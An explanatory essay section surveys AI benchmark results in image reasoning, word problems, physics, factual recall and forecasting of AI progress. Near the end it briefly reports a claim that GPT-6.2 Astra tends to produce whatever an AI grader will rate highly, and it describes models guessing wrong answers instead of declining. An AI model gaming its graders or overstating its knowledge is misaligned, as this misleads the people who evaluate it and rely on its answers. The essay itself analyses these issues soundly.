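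*DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) found that models had similar trouble with counting in solid geometry. The benchmark has 503 problems, each with a program that can change the numbers, the labels and the angle of the drawing. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 70.8%. It solved 85.3% of the volume problems and 83.6% of the area problems, but only 20.0% of the counting problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the counting problems, with 30.5%.

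Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to mental rotation and visualisation, which counting requires and a volume formula does not. But they describe the counting problems as combinatorial, so many may involve counting combinations. For example, finding how many pairs of a cube's edges are neither parallel nor touching takes some reasoning but can be done without a picture. Each of the 12 edges forms such a pair with four others, and 12 × 4 counts every pair twice, so the answer is 24. Misreading the picture was the most common error in the two models that Wu and colleagues analysed, but that analysis covered all the problems, not just counting. The low counting scores are therefore weaker evidence of poor vision than the block-counting results.

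All the models also did worse on the altered problems than on the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 20.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models had memorised some of the originals. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but a drawing can also be harder to read from a random camera angle than from one a textbook author chose.

Models improved at reading images in the following months. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many problems that the best models of 2025 could not, but described their geometric reasoning as comparable to that of young children.

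### Finding mistakes in furniture assembly

Epoch AI measured this progress with the Furniture Assembly Benchmark. Its researchers assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture and made some deliberate mistakes, such as fitting a part backwards. They took 60 photographs at different stages, some of which show correct work. A model receives one photograph, the official manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. It must decide whether there is a mistake, identify the step where it happened and explain what is wrong. According to Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, the researchers sometimes continued building after a mistake, so the latest visible step was not always the faulty one.

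The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 28%. By 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5 61%. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* reported that GPT-6 Astra was also the fastest model tested, taking a median of three minutes per photograph. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was about seven months behind the leaders on this test, compared with about 4.4 months in general ability.

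The tools alone cannot explain such high scores, because models used similar tools badly a year earlier. In Scale AI's *VisualToolBench*, a 2025 benchmark of tasks that require cropping or enhancing images, no model scored above 19%. That figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, since a task was included only if at least two of three leading models had failed it. But the main cause of failure was misreading the images, even though the models could crop them.

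Models also differed in how readily they reported mistakes. IT之家 noted that Gemini and Qwen models almost always assumed there was a mistake, while earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic often found nothing wrong. How subtle the mistake was, where the camera was and how much had been built afterwards mattered more than IKEA's complexity rating, which did not predict which furniture would be difficult.

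With only 60 photographs, chance could shift a score of 80% by about ten percentage points in either direction. The lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore uncertain, but the rise from 28% is far too large to be due to chance. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the results may not apply to other physical tasks, because the photographs come from only three assemblies.

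Finding mistakes is also easier than planning the work. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;* reports that the researchers first had models write assembly instructions and then tried to follow them, often with chaotic results. The related benchmark *Flat-Pack Bench* uses videos of furniture assembly, and the models tested on it had significant trouble tracking parts over time.

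### What people infer from a scene

Two weeks after the furniture results, a new benchmark produced much less favourable ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs, paintings and short videos. The questions are about things a scene implies but doesn't show directly, such as what has just happened, whether an object would fit in a gap or why someone stopped running. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have got most of its correct answers by guessing from the wording.

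Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives several questions that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got wrong on all three attempts. One shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models answered that there was too little space. Another shows a flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The flag is blowing towards the camera, but the models answered that the wind was from right to left.

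Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning that the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's identity, size or the direction it was facing. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture didn't show, and only 5% were errors of logic. The first two categories aren't clearly separated. The most common single cause, missing a decisive visual clue, accounted for 21% of the errors. Guo and colleagues count this as a failure of inference, but it could just as well be a failure of perception.

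The choice of questions probably widened the gap between people and models. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions and kept only those whose answers three successive reviewers accepted, so people were bound to do well. Grading was also strict, but that can't account for a gap of almost 40 percentage points, because the human participants faced the same rules. One question, for example, shows a painting of a traveller with two dogs and asks from which side of the frame the traveller entered. The expected answer is the bottom edge, and the models lost the point for answering "the lower-left side", which is close.

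Elorian, which created the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, develops visual AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing models interpret images poorly. There are some safeguards against bias. Others can examine the questions, and when Guo and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same answers, the grades agreed more than 95% of the time.

Recent models have improved quickly on this benchmark too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%.

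### Why the two tests give such different scores

The furniture test provides a manual that shows what each step should look like, so a model can compare the photograph with it. The model can also zoom in, and the mistake is always visible somewhere in the picture. Humanity's Sixth Sense provides no such reference, and Guo and colleagues rejected any question that a sharp close-up would answer, which removed many of the questions where zooming would help most.

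The main results for Humanity's Sixth Sense came from models working without tools. Guo and colleagues also ran some models as agents on 388 of the questions, using software that let them examine the images repeatedly. Three models took both this version and the furniture test:

| Model | Furniture test, with tools | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools | Humanity's Sixth Sense, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
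| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 30.5% | 51.3% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, which suggests that the tests measure related abilities. Tools account for much of the difference between the scores, especially for Claude Opus 5, which gained about 20 percentage points as an agent. But it needed a median of 72 steps per question, while people answer such questions almost at a glance.

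Zooming in helped the agents with some kinds of error but not others. Across four combinations of model and software, the number of missed clues fell from 154 to 110, and misidentified objects or roles fell from 181 to 147. But cases in which a model mistook things that overlap in the picture for things that line up in space fell only from 102 to 101, because zooming in on a flat image adds no information about depth.

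More reasoning didn't reliably help with such questions either. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, scored between 22% and 26% on questions about what is within reach, whatever its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5, which was nine percentage points behind it overall, scored between 56% and 63%. All these scores are multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 questions, but the difference between the models is too large to dismiss.

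*Perception First* (2026), which analyses a model's results on a different set of questions about what videos imply, also found that depth was among the hardest topics, along with viewpoint and the number of partly hidden things. Questions about causes and social situations were nearly solved. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, by contrast, social questions were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models, so the difficulty of social questions seems to depend on how they are written. In *Perception First*, a prompt that directed the model's attention to depth cues lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, because the model abandoned initial interpretations that had been correct.

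## Word problems and questions that depend on knowledge of the world

A word problem describes its scene in writing, so a model doesn't have to find the facts in a picture, where so many of the errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense began. But no description is complete, and the solver has to fill in the rest. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* divides the work into translating the text into arithmetic and then doing the arithmetic. It helps to divide it further, because models go wrong at different points:

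1. Decide which of the stated facts matter.
2. Supply the facts that the problem leaves unstated.
3. Write the equations.
4. Compute the result.
5. Check the result against the situation.

### The flagstone problem

GSM8K is a collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. In one, a landscaping company has to deliver 80 flagstones in a single trip. Each stone weighs 75 pounds and each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. How many trucks does the company need? The stones weigh 80 × 75 = 6,000 pounds in total, and 6,000 divided by 2,000 is 3.

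Three trucks would be enough for 6,000 pounds of sand, but a flagstone has to travel in one piece. A truck with 26 stones carries 1,950 pounds, and a 27th stone would bring the load to 2,025. Three trucks can therefore take only 78 stones, and the company needs a fourth for the last two. With ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, the calculation is

⌈80 / ⌊2,000 / 75⌋⌉ = ⌈80 / 26⌉ = 4

The arithmetic behind the wrong answer is correct. The mistake is at step 2, where the solver has to realise that the stones can't be split. Trying to load the trucks at step 5 would reveal the mistake, but a solver who gets exactly 3 has no reason to try. If each stone weighed 80 pounds, the same division would give 3.2, which anyone would round up to the correct answer, 4.

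In 2025, Epoch AI gave this problem to models ten times each. OpenAI's o4-mini never got it right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right three times, and Grok 4 got it right all ten times. On its own website, however, Grok 4 was wrong about half the time. The only earlier model to solve the problem reliably was Grok 3 in its reasoning mode. The evaluation's author also answered "three" at first, and compared the problem to psychological test questions that have an appealing but wrong answer.

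Epoch AI suggested that Grok 4 did well because it checked its first guess. But its checking was uneven, and on another GSM8K problem it correctly wrote how many a dozen is, then got the number wrong on the next line. These counts are over a year old, and the problem and its answer are now public, so a newer model could answer correctly from memory.

### School problems with altered details

Researchers at Apple were also concerned that models might be answering from memory when they released *GSM-Symbolic* in October 2024 (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). GSM8K is so widely used that models may have seen its problems in training, so the researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In one original problem, a boy has 62 toys, made up of 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, so there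 must be 14 balls. A model that can reason its way to 14 should also be able to solve the problem when the numbers change.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, but GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

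ICLR Blogposts raised two objections. The first is that some variation would occur by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time will typically score about four points above or below 80 on 100 questions. The second is that the new problems had harder arithmetic. In the toy problem, the template allowed totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could not produce the original numbers. ICLR Blogposts estimated from addition tests that a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, would do all the sums in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with more realistic ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points over all the problems. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was less than one point.

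*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models. It confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems to compare with. But these findings make it hard to argue that one general defect explains the results, especially as the models that did get worse had different weaknesses.

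The most widely cited result came from another version of the test, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by up to 65%, with GPT-4o dropping from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as evidence that models match patterns without understanding the problem, since the models' training problems usually contained only necessary information. The models failed at the first of the five steps.

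Apple did not release its problems with added clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, 945 of which were usable. Three models' scores fell about as much on the resulting problems as in the original study. But many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. One stated that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant, such as one about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors when the customer wanted fewer. On the problems with these 117 clauses, the models lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

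*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But one of the three models it tested was GPT-4o, in the version that was current when Apple did its study, and it also handled the clearly irrelevant clauses. The better explanation is that the test was ambiguous from the start. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so using it is a reasonable interpretation of what the questioner wants.

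This rebuttal also has a weakness, because a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant and may have kept the ones that language models can easily ignore. A second model judged the clauses and would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero with its selection.

### Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive because the car has to be there, as in Anuradha Weeraman's question about the repair shop.

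Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put the car wash question to 53 models, and 11 correctly chose to drive on the first attempt (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). He then gave each model ten more attempts. Five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

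Some models gave odd explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive on its first attempt, but only because it calculated that producing the food to fuel a 50-metre walk causes more pollution than driving. In the ten later attempts it gave the same argument but chose to walk.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested which prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 use the fact that a car wash needs a car. Jo ran each prompt 20 times. The model never got the bare question right. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt included details of the car and where it was parked, and 85% of the time when the prompt instead told it to write out the situation and the task before choosing an action. Stating the goal seems to have helped more than extra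 facts, although the result comes from one question and one model.

A correct answer can also come from a habit of choosing the safer option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" to every question of this kind. One can test for this by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They built 100 pairs of almost identical questions, with an unstated requirement that applies to only one question in each pair. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", because a couch is too heavy to carry. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to each version.

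A model's *selectivity* is how often it acts on the requirement when it applies, minus how often it does so when it doesn't. A model that always says "drive" gets every ordinary car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
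| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study assumed requirements that didn't exist more often than they overlooked real ones. The exception was questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. On these, the models acted on the requirement 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

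Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. In both cases the preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve, but the car-wash curve was lower. Six of the models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 metres and three kilometres. They seem to weigh the need for the car against the distance, when that need should settle the question by itself.

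Jo's remedy may not work more widely. Li and colleagues gave four models three similar instructions, such as to list the conditions the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Telling a model to look for requirements can also lead it to find ones that aren't there.

Numbers make unstated facts easier to miss. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but are impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes figures that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the impossibility and declined to make a plan 54.8% of the time. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time, and models failed more often on requests with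 more numbers.

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them. The models' behavior after noticing a problem is more informative. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, noticed the impossibility but carried out the request anyway in 44% of cases, more often than it declined. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact without the task, models that had gone along with a request could often state the fact correctly, so a model can evidently know a fact and still fail to use it when a request depends on it.

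### Physics and medicine

Physics is a good test of whether models do badly whenever the real world comes in, as these examples might suggest. It is about the real world but uses much of the same mathematics as the problems that models solve well.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it solved 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found the mistakes in the experts' solutions.

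These problems state nearly everything the solver needs. One is about how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid. The original version required a general formula. The organisers added the axion's mass and speed, the strength of its interaction with light and the properties of the material, so that the answer would be a number a program could check. Most of the problems also extend a known method to a new case, so the solver has to find the method and adapt it correctly.

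The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed is less precisely defined. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and the solver has to allow for slightly imprecise data and some play on the terms of the question. No other model solved it either. Some of the other models' errors resembled those that models make on school problems. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used that paper's starting values instead of the ones in the question. It did not make this mistake when it had no web access.

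Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-defined calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has chosen a theory, decided what question to answer with it and turned that question into something they can calculate. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of 56 tasks from physicists' own research, leaves more of this to the model. Each task begins with a short brief like one a supervisor might give a new researcher. The model has to read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper.

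Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23%. To pass, an attempt needed correct numbers and a paper that met the task author's essential requirements. Judged on the numbers alone, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39%.

Experts read all 168 attempts from an earlier run by GPT-6 Astra and attributed 48% of the failures to a lack of rigour and 34% to poor intuition about what mattered, with some failures counted under both. They found that ignorance of physics was not the main problem. In some cases, the model checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. In others, it missed the main source of error in an experiment, although it had the relevant knowledge.

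Both benchmarks are about physics, so the subject can't explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on one and 23% on the other. How complete the questions were probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The projects behind FrontierPhysics were also much bigger, taking about 270 days on average, and the grading covered the writing as well as the results. You et al. also found that the graders had failed nine of GPT-6 Astra's attempts that should have passed.

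In one medical study, however, an AI system did well on cases that started out incomplete. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the study, which the company published in Science. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The simulations didn't cover examining a patient in person.

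A model can evidently cope with missing information when the task makes clear that something is missing and provides a way to get it. A diagnosis, for example, obviously requires more than the patient's first complaint. The car-wash question and the flagstone problem, however, look complete. The solver already knows the fact missing from each, but nothing prompts the solver to think of it. A supervisor's brief falls in between, since it clearly leaves many choices open but doesn't indicate which of them will decide the result.

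### Facts that cannot be worked out

Anyone who thinks about the flagstones for long enough can work out that they have to stay whole, but thinking won't reveal the year a particular company was founded. A model that hasn't learned such a fact has to look it up or answer "I don't know".

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models do this. It asks factual questions from a range of economically relevant fields, and a model may decline to answer. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one takes a point away, and declining leaves the score unchanged. Artificial Analysis reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering changes its score on average by

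p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. An ordinary test counts only correct answers, so a guess can never lower the score.

The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10 of its 70 answers were wrong.

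This rate varied widely between the leading models of autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models that answer more questions correctly do not necessarily guess less. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions Opus answered about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly, while Gemini answered about 59 correctly and only five wrongly. Opus had more correct answers but scored lower because it guessed more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but came third with a score of 46, which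 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly.

A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But the spread in rates suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train their models. A developer who rewards only correct answers teaches a model to guess, because declining never earns a reward.

A wrong fact is harder to detect than a wrong step in a proof. A checker can find the bad step using only the proof and the rules. The solver can also find the mistake in the flagstone problem by working through the truckloads on paper. But if an answer gives a false founding year, nothing else in the answer reveals the error, so the checker needs an outside source that records the right year.

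Prose proofs can contain errors of this kind because they cite other people's results. A referee could find the false citations in First Proof's second batch only by looking up the papers. In Lean, a cited theorem needs a proof too, so a misremembered result produces an error message.

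## What uneven ability means for forecasting AI progress

Hardly any forecaster expected the proofs of 2026. Understanding AI reported that superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, noting that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

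A single miss at 10% proves little, because one in ten such events should happen even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster. But these misses were all in the same direction, and they were not the first. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its follow-up paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, checked their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. It found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated progress in AI.

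### What the forecasters assumed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained how he had approached an earlier and slightly different question about how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. He answered 2%, 40% and 80%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both the experts and the superforecasters on the Institute's panel.

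Mayland's 2% mainly reflected the Clay Institute's rules, not AI's ability. A problem counted as solved only when the institute recognized the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore needed a published solution by the end of 2025. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved by then, the institute's decision came seven years after publication.

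Forecasting tournaments often use the *Brier score*, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the Clay Institute accepts no solution by the end of 2027, Mayland's forecast will score 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the proofs of autumn 2026 and answered 90%, without reading the rules, will score 0.81. The outcome for 2030 may also depend on procedure. If a journal published Alpöge's proof in mid-2027, the institute could not accept it before mid-2029. Globes reported that the institute had not finished its official verification or decided whether Alpöge was eligible for the prize, since it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to play such a part.

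The forecasting site Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer of 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof could not settle this question even after publication, because he directed the work. A late date on such a question may therefore reflect the conditions as much as doubt about what models can do.

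Other assumptions were about mathematics. Mayland noted that people had worked on the seven problems for roughly a century on average and had solved only one, which he called slow progress. But that record covers only human mathematicians, and he knew it might mislead him. He said that if he had underestimated AI, Moravec's paradox would be the most likely reason. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was right to within a few months about when one would be solved, although OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, announced the Navier–Stokes proof.

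Tao had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved because, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026, mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. The proof may well contain such a connection. In a letter that Zvi quotes, Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis using functions that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, an operation from the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X links. Tao could have been right about what the proof required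 and wrong only about how soon a model could help find it.

Many people also expected AI to master subjects in roughly the order that people do. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that mathematics was expected to be one of the last fields AI would transform. Five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had celebrated when a model scored 55% on grade-school problems, a little below the 60% scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve. Anyone who expected AI to master what people find easy first would have predicted that models would count letters reliably long before they proved new theorems.

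### How many scores become one index

Forecasters need something to extrapolate, and a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, since models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

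C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1 and C is two units above D, it is 88%. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with each of them. Epoch AI then rescales C for publication. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first.

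One number can summarize a model's ability well because models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. Training a larger model on more data, for example, tends to raise its scores in mathematics, programming and science together. But suppose two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of images, both have D = 0 and a = 1. Model A scores 90% in mathematics and 50% on images, while model B scores 50% in mathematics and 90% on images. The best-fitting C for each model is about 0.85, which gives an expected score of 70% on both benchmarks. That is the correct average for each model and each benchmark, but all four predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points.

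A weakness that every model shares is even harder to see. If all models do badly at counting blocks in a drawing, the program gives that benchmark a high D, just as it would for a benchmark of research mathematics. The formula has no term for human performance, so the index is the same whether or not adults find the blocks easy to count.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) offers three reasons why AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than its effect on the economy. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Designers also tend to set the difficulty so that a test separates new models from older ones, which makes the scores a poor guide to how either would compare with a person doing a job.

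### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work to get around these problems. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand several of his tasks to models, which failed them all. By October the project had grown to 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Models had to find the relevant background and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. The staff then judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available marks on average.

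A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for their successors. The two new models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

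A model can average above 80% and still fail every task because the graders gave marks for parts of the work. An article with accurate data and good charts that misses the main finding could earn most of the marks, but an editor would still have to rewrite it. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only a handful of tasks, and a different set might have favoured GPT-6.2 Astra more. But tests with a single correct answer would rarely reveal the faults that Hong describes. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

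Zvi makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. He also says it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If so, automatically graded tests would overstate its usefulness more than they would for other models.

### METR's time horizon

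The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds out how long each task takes skilled people, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, though it may finish the others much faster than a person would.

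A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the horizon. With a 27-hour horizon, this gives 80% success on tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A real model's curve may be steeper or shallower, but the horizon for dependable work is always shorter than the headline figure.

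In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. If that continued, the longest would be about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks, and longer than a working year by late 2028.

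The tasks are mostly in software, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set with checkable answers. Developers can train models most easily on tasks like these, so the horizon probably grows faster there than in work that is hard to grade. METR found, though, that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these figures greatly exaggerate what models can do on real research. He cites data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed 46% of them without help. Under the simple formula above, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. A 46% success rate corresponds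 to a horizon of only about two and a half hours.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents and may have left out the easiest or the hardest. But a tenfold difference is too large to dismiss, and its direction is what we would expect if real tasks leave more unstated than METR's do.

Naam's other claim, that progress on OpenAI's real tasks is much slower than the charts predict, is less clear. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. By the same formula, the horizon rose from about 54 minutes to two and a half hours, doubling about every four and a half months, although a steeper curve would make the growth slower. Naam looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Agents could have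 become much more likely to succeed at difficult tasks without becoming dependable at long ones.

### Why the weakest steps matter most

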